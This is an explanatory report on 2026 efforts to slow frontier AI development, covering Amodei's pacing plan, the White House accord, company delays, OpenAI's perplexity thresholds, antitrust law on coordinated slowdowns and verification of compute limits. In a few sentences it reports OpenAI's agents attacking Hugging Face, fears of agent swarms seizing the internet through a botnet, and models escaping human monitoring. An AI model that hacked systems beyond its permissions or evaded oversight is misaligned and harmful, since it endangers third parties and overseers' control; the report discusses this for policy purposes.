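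The EU's power also depends on developers wanting access to its market. If a developer finds the rules too burdensome, it can keep a model out of Europe and go on training it elsewhere. The EU would then lose the use of the model but still face much of the danger, since an AI system that attacks computers over the internet can reach European ones from anywhere.

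## The 2026 proposal by American developers to slow down together

In 2026, employees and then chief executives of leading American developers asked for a limit on the speed of AI progress, which the EU's rules do not include. They wanted the whole industry to slow down together so that no company would fall behind by being careful.

### The employees' statement

In July more than 1,100 people who work in AI signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help pace the technology deliberately, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request, according to coverage collected by The AI Daily Brief. Employees can't bind their own company, let alone a rival, so it made sense to ask the government.

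Days earlier, nearly every major technology company had signed a letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. Nvidia and Microsoft led the effort, and OpenAI joined after a short delay. Anthropic did not sign.

The employees' request raised the question of whether the United States could slow down without China. In August the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argued for starting with domestic rules and then expanding them into an international agreement. American limits would also slow Chinese developers, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and weaker algorithms to steal. The less Chinese companies depend on American work, the less this would slow them and the more ground the United States would lose.

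### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a plan for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and gave two reasons for it. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build the next generation of models. He wrote that this had made progress drastically faster since the summer. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

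In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. By 2026, he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists the work he wanted done in that time, including alignment, testing and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

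His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models and training.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

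Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it promised to take whatever its rivals did. Evaluators slow a company down very little, so Anthropic risked little by making this promise alone. The first step could also make the second easier by letting developers confirm that their rivals had slowed down.

### Who endorsed the plan and who committed to it

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support soon after the essay appeared, Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. He also committed OpenAI to letting in independent evaluators. Alberto mentions no commitments from Musk or Hassabis.

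Even Altman's promise covered only the evaluators. Musk and Hassabis could praise a joint slowdown without giving anything up, because nobody had arranged one. Their support is still useful to a negotiator because it suggests that xAI and Google might accept a limit that bound everyone.

Google did not slow its releases in the meantime. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This was consistent with what Hassabis had said, because he had never offered to slow down alone, but it shows that an endorsement changes little before there is an agreement to join.

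### What the plan offered those who refused

Amodei argued that if all developers slowed down together, they could do the safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta believed that the market already made companies careful, so he had no use for a promise that others would slow down.

Nvidia had even less reason to agree. Jensen Huang opposed any slowdown, which would probably reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. Amodei also wanted to keep American export controls, which limit Nvidia's sales to China. The plan offered Nvidia no compensation for any lost sales.

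President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Beijing also dismissed the plan. Amodei had tried to meet Trump's concern by arguing that coordinated pacing would preserve the American lead. According to Alberto, Altman responded by suggesting that the president could win a Nobel Peace Prize. Prestige is an easy side payment to offer and may work better on a politician than on a company, but it did not change Trump's answer.

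In early August the US government met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to settle how it would oversee frontier models. Smaller labs were already complaining that they had been left out and could not see the rules, as Nolan reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Exempting companies far from the frontier would spare them the cost of compliance, but those that hoped to catch up would still want a say in rules they might later have to follow.

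A limit on using models to build better ones would pose a further problem for makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They cannot stop other people from using a model this way once they have published it, so they would have to delay publication. A company that keeps its model private could sell access to it and restrict only its own research.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. The signatories included both of the main corporate opponents of Amodei's plan. The accord is one page long and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

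| Subject | Amodei's plan of 12 September | The accord of 29 September |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Limits on the rate of unchecked progress | No limit |
| Outside scrutiny | Evaluators with continuing, employee-like access, who also report incidents | An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the company's controls work |
| Internal controls | Companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models | Companies monitor models during training and use, and an internal team checks the controls |
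| Company boards | Not part of the three steps | An independent committee of directors receives reports and makes sure the company fixes problems |
| Coordination | Common safety standards among developers in democracies | Regular meetings on standards and best practices |
| Other countries | Coordination with authoritarian governments where possible | No commitment |
| Law | Governments should require evaluators at every frontier developer | It "may make sense to codify these steps" over time |

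The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) prints most of the accord's wording. The accord says companies should make sure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which directly addresses the summer's incidents. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the four layers of control do not include a common auditor or a single method of testing. Two companies could therefore both comply while their auditors looked for different things.

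The accord attracted Meta and Nvidia largely because it dropped the limit on speed, which both had opposed. It kept the outside assessment, which Zuckerberg had already said he wanted more of. He called the accord "a significant positive step". The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* says that the commitments go little further than those that frontier developers had already made.

Companies had reasons to sign besides the lower demands. The president hosted the signing, and a company that refused would have stood out. More than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter rules for AI, according to a poll cited in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026). The voluntary accord was also meant to avoid new regulation, so a company that feared a law had good reason to sign.

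The clause about future laws was vague enough that the signatories could accept the same text and draw opposite conclusions from it. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as settled (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). China's clause on peaceful nuclear explosions in the test ban also postponed a disagreement, but the test ban at least prohibited the explosions in the meantime.

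The White House also made some concessions. Officials had distrusted the groups best placed to assess AI models because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI. Trump's endorsement of outside evaluators made it harder for his officials to dismiss these groups. The promise of regular meetings may also matter, because Amodei had said companies would need a waiver from competition law to discuss pacing.

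The accord had wide membership only among the leading developers. The chief executives of Microsoft and AMD, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and two Palantir executives attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

### The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic

Two companies delayed some of their own work even though the industry had no agreement to slow down. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to improve safety and security. Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training (the main training run) for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

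Amodei announced the delay on 30 November in the second part of his essay. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* quotes him as saying that no safety or security incident had prompted it. Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and promised to extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. It had also postponed full internal use of a frontier model.

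UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow. Anthropic also began training sensitive models on isolated groups of computers to make them harder to steal. Smaller research projects continued, however, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up some of the lost time.

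Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He put their lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Anthropic could therefore accept one such delay, but a few more would use up much of the lead if Chinese developers kept going.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the new run begin. The company also decides when its safety work is good enough. The best evidence that the delay was real is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. It disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors, and a false statement there could have brought legal penalties.

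Securities law might therefore help to enforce some voluntary limits on listed companies. But it punishes a company for misleading investors, so Anthropic could lawfully end its delay early as long as it did not deceive them. An agreement to slow down would need to bind the company to the delay itself.

Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic's June offer to slow down applied only if every rival did the same. The November delay had no such condition, so Anthropic could begin without anyone's agreement. However, its rivals benefited from its restraint without having to do anything in return.

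### A waiting period for new models

Anthropic also tried out a rule that it wants Congress to impose on everyone. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified government agency could extend. He compared the wait to the control rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

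The rule limits how quickly one model's improvements can feed into the next. If each model must wait 60 days before it helps build its successor, at most six models a year can each build on the one before. A 90-day wait allows four, and Anthropic's 14-day wait allows 26. Anthropic's version would therefore do little to slow a fast cycle, though it would give people some time to study each new model before it helps build the next.

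How much progress a developer loses by waiting depends on how much the new model would have sped up its research. If the new model would make research 20 per cent faster than the previous model did, the developer loses 14 × 0.2 = 2.8 days of progress at the old speed during a 14-day wait, and 18 days during a 90-day wait. If the new model would double the speed of research, the losses are 14 and 90 days.

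Reuters reports that METR, the evaluation group working inside Anthropic, found that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast as they would with no AI help. Replacing one model with the next probably speeds up progress much less. Developers may therefore find a waiting period easier to accept now than after recursive self-improvement has gone further, when waiting would slow them down more and matter more for safety.

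The rule might also appeal to companies behind the leaders. If the law covered only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own rule does, a trailing developer could use its new model immediately and catch up while the leader waited. This would serve as a modernisation accommodation without a separate exemption.

The exemption for safety work is the hardest part to police. A model that makes training more reliable may improve both safety and capability, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself whether a project counts as safety work. A developer determined to keep going could label much of its ordinary research as alignment, and it would gain more by doing so the longer the legal wait lasted.

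### Why Amodei turned to law

Amodei had long relied on the race to the top to spread good practices. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Recruitment in effect puts pressure on holdouts, though Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear.

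OpenAI adopted the idea of embedded evaluators almost at once, which seemed to support Amodei's theory. But Mowshowitz writes that neither company has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both have commercial secrets to protect. Developers will probably be even less willing to imitate a real slowdown. A company can copy a safety practice to win recruits and customers, but when one developer slows down, its rivals may gain more by overtaking it than by slowing down too.

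On 30 November Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law". With a law, nobody would have to persuade Zuckerberg of the danger, and Anthropic would not have to guess whether Google would follow its example. Competitors would also have much less need to negotiate a slowdown among themselves.

He had been moving towards this for months. In June Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had argued that it was no longer enough for companies to publish their safety practices. Amodei's new outline for a federal law had five parts:

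- Companies would assess the risks of a model before training it, using it internally or selling it, and report serious incidents publicly.
- Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test models for biological and cyber threats, loss of control and dangers to national security, and a regulator could block a model that was too dangerous.
- Frontier developers would have to admit embedded evaluators.
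- A waiting period would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement.
- The law would pace the frontier more generally.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that the regulator would have the power to block both the training and the release of models. Amodei's testing rule would then limit training runs by imposing a safety condition on them.

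Such a law could bind every company, so Amodei would no longer need Meta's consent. He would instead have to bargain in Washington for a majority in Congress and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Trump had already refused a slowdown, and companies that opposed the law could lobby against it.

One obvious concession would be preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. Companies that dislike following many different state rules might accept a stricter federal law in exchange. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as wanting the federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they obeyed the law. Both positions make the proposal stronger but give Meta less reason to stop resisting it.

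A federal law also wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei answers that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and he supports three bills, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts, to help restrain China. For Nvidia, this would again mean a slower market at home and tighter controls abroad.

A legal duty would not guarantee real compliance either. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write a risk-report requirement that xAI or Meta would find hard to satisfy on paper. He points out that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and kept a separate one as its real policy. The waiting period would be easier to define than a good risk report, but a regulator would still need to see what a developer's models were doing.

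### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for limits on how much smarter than people superintelligent systems may become. The limits could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

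Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it was too far beyond human understanding. They wanted the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor what a model is doing, because this has become harder as models have improved. They thought society should decide how far AI should eventually exceed human intelligence.

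To set the thresholds they would use perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower values are better. Developers usually report its logarithm:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the measure on 22 November and published the company's figures, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The second column below converts those figures into a typical probability, e raised to minus the log-perplexity.

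| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | The next transformative abilities that OpenAI expects |

Pachocki proposed that developers commit to staying above a common perplexity limit until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. One milestone might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

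Unlike a compute cap, a perplexity limit should account for better algorithms. If an algorithm produces a stronger model from the same number of operations, the model's perplexity should fall while its FLOP count stays the same. But perplexity doesn't capture improvements from longer reasoning, as Pachocki acknowledged, so a developer could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

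Results are also difficult to compare between companies. The gap between the model that solved open problems and the abilities OpenAI expects next is only about 0.06, and a different test set could easily change a result by more than that. OpenAI's figures come from its private code, so outsiders can't reproduce them. A shared limit would need a common test that no developer had trained on.

Altman and Brockman complained that OpenAI makes major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". They said that the September pause had come at "a real competitive cost". OpenAI presents itself as wanting assurance about other labs. Publishing its perplexity figures gave rivals some information about its progress, but OpenAI would get no assurance in return until a rival published comparable figures.

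Diario TI reports that the proposal did not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or provide a penalty for breaking it. It relied on standards agreed between companies, whereas Amodei wanted a law. Altman himself called it "a high-level idea", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

The two proposals could still work together. Amodei welcomed OpenAI's use of perplexity as a step towards a common measure of capability, and a law could use such a measure to decide which models must wait. Trailing companies might prefer OpenAI's approach because a fixed ceiling, like a compute cap, would stop the leader first. But Meta and Nvidia would have no more reason to accept that approach voluntarily than they had to accept Amodei's plan in September.

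### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

In 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation had often drawn this accusation. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, repeated it after the November essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that rules for companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and keep newcomers out.

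The timing also invited suspicion. Anthropic had begun trading on Nasdaq on 19 November after raising $81.3 billion, and Amodei published his essay 11 days later. The shares rose about 10 per cent that day. But Tech Trenches notes that some funds had to buy the shares because an index provider was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the day's close, so the rise doesn't show that investors expected to profit from the proposal.

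Some of Amodei's terms would protect incumbents. Testing, security and embedded evaluators cost money, and a large company can spread the cost over far more sales than a new one can. Anthropic has already built much of what it wants the law to require. Like DuPont, it could profit from a rule that also reduced a real danger, so its commercial interest does not by itself make the rule bad.

Other terms count against the charge. The waiting period would mainly restrict the leaders. Amodei also wants to preserve liability and most of the states' freedom to regulate, both of which a company seeking protection would normally oppose. Anthropic also delayed its training run before any law required it to.

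Sacks's objection applies in some ways more strongly to the accord he welcomed. Six of the industry's largest companies promised to meet regularly and set standards, and no smaller developers signed. The standards are voluntary, so they cannot directly shut anyone out, but Congress might later base a law on them. Including smaller and open-weight developers in the meetings would answer part of his objection and have few drawbacks.

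Le Pogam's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but doesn't discuss controlling the officials who could shut it down. An agency that could extend a waiting period might do so for a company the president disliked. Anthropic has poor relations with the Trump administration, so it could be the first to suffer. Fixed criteria and a right of appeal to the courts would reduce the risk, though a developer could lose its lead during an appeal that took months, even if it won.

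## Whether competition law lets developers agree to slow down

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei proposed that developers slow down together, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They claim that the companies had already agreed to a slowdown and that the agreement broke American competition law. Meta, which opposed a slowdown, is not a defendant.

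### The subscribers' case

The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* are suing under section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 law that bans agreements in restraint of trade. As evidence of an agreement, they cite Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' public replies that day as acceptances (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

The plaintiffs also allege that the companies coordinated in private. In July executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and the plaintiffs say a working group of company representatives has met regularly since. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the three companies had been working together for several weeks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* describes these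 talks as about safety, not a slowdown. The evidence against SpaceXAI looks weaker, because it is mainly a post in which Musk wrote "Dario is right".

The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay for a stream of improvements, so if the companies agree to improve their models more slowly, customers get less at the same price. They call the difference a "quality-adjusted overcharge". If a slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth only $18, ten million subscribers would lose $240 million in a year, and antitrust law would triple the damages to $720 million. The hard part is proving how good the models would have been without an agreement. The plaintiffs concede that the effect on products has not yet appeared, but they also want a court order to end the alleged agreement.

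SpaceXAI invoked arbitration and tried to separate itself from the case, which the plaintiffs opposed in October. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to separate the company. That decision did not settle whether the companies had agreed to anything illegal. The court scheduled its first case conference for 23 December.

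### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 covers only joint action. Anthropic can slow down alone for any reason, and each of its rivals can independently decide to do the same. The companies break the law only if they act on a shared plan, but a plan can count as shared even if it is unwritten and entirely public.

Similar behaviour alone does not prove a shared plan. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court dismissed a complaint against telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories, because each could have had its own reasons for doing so. Plaintiffs need further evidence, such as evidence that a company acted in a way that would have hurt it unless its rivals did the same. The July statement helps the subscribers because it suggests that the companies thought slowing down alone would hurt them too much.

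A court may also infer an agreement when several companies act on the same invitation. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight and asked them to impose the same restrictions on competing cinemas. The distributors largely did so. The Court found an agreement without direct evidence that they had talked to one another, because each knew that the plan depended on the others.

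Amodei's essay was an even more public invitation, but the distributors had changed how they did business, whereas the AI companies mostly expressed support. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reproduces the post in which Altman committed only to admitting independent evaluators. OpenAI paused some work that September, but it cited its own safety and security reasons, and Google kept releasing models. The subscribers' case would be much stronger if the private talks turned out to have covered dates or limits.

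Inviting a rival to make an agreement can cause legal trouble even if the rival doesn't accept. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, can act against unfair methods of competition under a separate statute. In 2006 it accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, of using a call with investors to invite its main rival to end a price war, and Valassis settled. Subscribers can't sue under that statute, but a developer that publicly offers to stop if a rival stops could face an FTC case.

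### Why safety is a weak defence

If there was an agreement, the court must decide which standard to apply. Judges condemn some agreements, including price-fixing and plain restrictions on output, without considering the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

The American law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction on output, and that a safety justification would then probably not save it. A promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable would be much easier to defend. Developers could reply that courts have almost no experience with pacing agreements and should not condemn one automatically. But even under the rule of reason, they could not simply argue that a slowdown prevents a catastrophe.

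In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a public safety defence of an agreement that restricted competition. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that price competition would encourage cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Court did not consider whether price competition was dangerous. It held that, under the rule of reason, companies may defend an agreement by showing that it helps competition, but not by arguing that competition itself is unreasonable. Anyone who wanted an exception for dangerous products would have to ask Congress.

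The plaintiffs make the same point in a passage quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, denying that companies may "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". Amodei's case for a joint slowdown is uncomfortably close to the engineers' argument. He could answer that customers can choose a careful engineer, while much of the danger from AI falls on people who never bought it. But a badly designed bridge also endangers people who didn't hire the engineer, and the Court still told the engineers to take their argument to Congress.

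Developers could defend a common safety test more easily than a cap on progress, because the test would help customers compare models and give companies a reason to compete on safety. That argument would not justify a cap.

### Carmakers and pollution controls

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association. Since the 1950s the companies had shared research and patents on devices to reduce pollution. The department alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in developing the devices or fitting them to cars. It said, for example, that in 1961 they had agreed to wait a year before fitting cars outside California with a device to control crankcase fumes, although some of them had been willing to do so sooner.

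The companies settled later that year without admitting the charges. The consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and required them to license their patents royalty-free. Because there was no trial, the decree sets no binding rule for later cases. But it shows that officials may challenge companies' cooperation on a public danger if the cooperation removes each company's reason to act first.

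This could affect promises about safeguards as well as speed. If AI developers agreed that none would adopt stronger security until all did, their agreement would be much like the one the department accused the carmakers of making. An agreement to slow capability is different because it delays the source of the danger rather than the remedy. Plaintiffs could still argue that competition would have produced safer models as well as more capable ones.

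### Why bargaining is riskier than pausing alone

A company that pauses alone asks nothing of its rivals. A conditional commitment to pause looks more like an offer, which a rival appears to accept if it stops in response. Anthropic's November delay is therefore easier to defend than its conditional June offer. Details such as named companies, a start date and an inspector make a conditional pledge credible, but they also make it look more like a contract.

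Side payments add to the risk. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013) the Supreme Court held that a drug company could break antitrust law by making a large payment to a competitor to delay a cheaper version of its drug. A developer that gave a rival money or chips to postpone a training run would be making a similar deal. Licensing a safety tool to the rival would raise less concern if the rival stayed free to train.

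Joint penalties on holdouts may carry the greatest legal risk. If several companies agreed to withhold cloud computing or data from a developer until it slowed down, the developer could sue them over a group boycott and seek triple damages. The Montreal Protocol's trade bans did not raise this problem because governments imposed them.

Each member of an illegal agreement, however small, can also be liable for all the damages and has no right to make the others pay a share. In the subscription example, a company with a tenth of the customers could owe the whole $720 million.

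In the earlier four-developer example, the fourth developer needed a side payment of more than 1 to join. If joining also brings a one-in-ten chance of a legal loss worth 5, the payment must exceed 1.5. A free rider can also use the legal risk as an excuse, claiming that it would slow down if its lawyers allowed it.

### Lawful routes to a slowdown

Congress and the courts have created several protections for companies that cooperate, but most of them do not protect a promise to slow down.

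| Route | What companies may do | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Share the kinds of safety information that the agencies describe | States and private plaintiffs can still sue |
| Business review letter | Carry out a specific plan after the Justice Department says it does not intend to challenge it | The department can change its mind, and others can still sue |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Do research and testing together under the rule of reason | Restrictions on members' separate research |
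| Defense Production Act | Act together under a government-sponsored agreement | Anything outside the agreement |
| Petitioning government | Lobby together for legal limits | A private slowdown in the meantime |
| New exemption | Whatever Congress permits | Lawsuits under foreign competition law |
| Regulation | Follow the same limit without agreeing to it | Private deals that go beyond the rule |

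Agencies could issue guidance quickly because they don't need a new law. In a 2014 statement, the FTC and the Justice Department said sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. In September 2026 Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, said the administration was considering an update to cover AI risks, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the 2014 approach does not necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development or release timing.

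A developer could instead ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan. *What To Know As DOJ Antitrust Biz Review Letters Return* (Phelan, Folio and Worth, 2026) describes the department's revival of these reviews in August. A favourable letter might persuade a nervous holdout to join a testing programme. It would not stop subscribers from suing, although a court might give some weight to the department's view.

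The research-venture statute offers firmer protection. Companies that notify the government about a joint research project are liable only for actual damages, instead of triple damages, if a court later finds the project illegal. But the statute generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research, except as needed to protect confidential information. Developers could therefore use it to jointly study how to control advanced models, but not to agree to delay their own models.

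The Defense Production Act comes closer to covering a slowdown. When the president finds a direct threat to national defence, officials can sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies, and members who follow its terms have a defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not work. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. Using it to slow production would be unusual and would need the support of Trump, who has rejected a slowdown. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026) notes that the White House accord he signed with the companies in September gave them no immunity.

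Companies can also lobby together for limits, even ones that would hurt a competitor. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs told the court they don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption. If the government then imposed a cap, developers could follow it without making an agreement that subscribers could challenge.

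### The dispute over an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin giving people confidence in its safety work.

Several current and former competition officials also say existing law is enough. Mondaq quotes Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, as saying antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Woodward offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One expert warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

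Those who want more protection reply that companies can't rely on an official's opinion when customers can sue. Even one of the Chamber's experts who opposed an exemption conceded that fear of lawsuits might deter useful cooperation. The subscribers' suit shows that this fear has some basis, though not that the companies would lose. Companies also lack general guidance, because the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* reported that the agencies asked for public comments in 2026 but had not issued a replacement.

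Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides mean different kinds of cooperation. Kanter is probably right that developers can test models together or warn one another about attacks. But that doesn't help a company that will slow down only if its rivals do. A proposal from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff wouldn't help such a company either. According to Asianet Newsable, it would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Most of that is the kind of cooperation the officials say is already legal. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

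FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said at Georgetown University in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both an antitrust exemption and new regulations, because the regulations could keep out competitors. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving his personal opinion. A month earlier, he had praised competition among model developers, citing their almost weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). A successful slowdown might therefore remove the evidence that reassured him. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

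Ferguson's objection is strongest against an exemption that lets today's leading developers decide who may compete with them. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring a government official at every meeting, opening membership to any developer that meets published criteria, and ending the exemption after a fixed period. It could also exempt agreements to limit the largest training runs but not agreements on prices or customers. The exemption would still need a rule on whether members may jointly cut off a company that refuses to slow down. Allowing this would give them the power that Ferguson fears, but without it they would need the government to impose any penalty.

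## How compliance with a training limit could be checked

Even if competition law let developers slow down together, each would want proof that the others were doing so, because a rival could train in secret and take the lead if the checks were too weak. Each would also worry that intrusive checks might let rivals or inspectors learn secrets worth more to it than the agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls this conflict the transparency-security tradeoff.

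### Secrecy as a reason to refuse

CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that companies fear outside evaluators could take their secrets to rivals. A company's most valuable secrets are its models' parameters, its training methods and its data. A thief who copies the parameters gets the model without paying to train it. Methods are even easier to take, because an engineer can remember them.

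Governments may have more to hide, since their armed forces and intelligence agencies could run secret work on the same chips. A list of data centres could also help an adversary choose targets. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reply in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

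A developer that plans to cheat can also use secrecy as an excuse to refuse checks. It helps to offer a check that reveals little beyond whether the developer is complying, because a developer that only wants to protect its secrets then has little reason to refuse. The offer does not reduce a cheating developer's reason to refuse.

### The chips behind a run of 10²⁵ FLOP

Suppose a limit forbids training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100-class chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 40 per cent of its peak speed. With 86,400 seconds in a day, a run at the limit takes

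10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 290,000 chip-days

A chip-day is one chip working for one day, so the run needs about 3,200 chips for 90 days, 9,600 chips for 30 days or 800 chips for a year. The 16,384 chips that Meta used for Llama 3.1 could finish it in 18 days.

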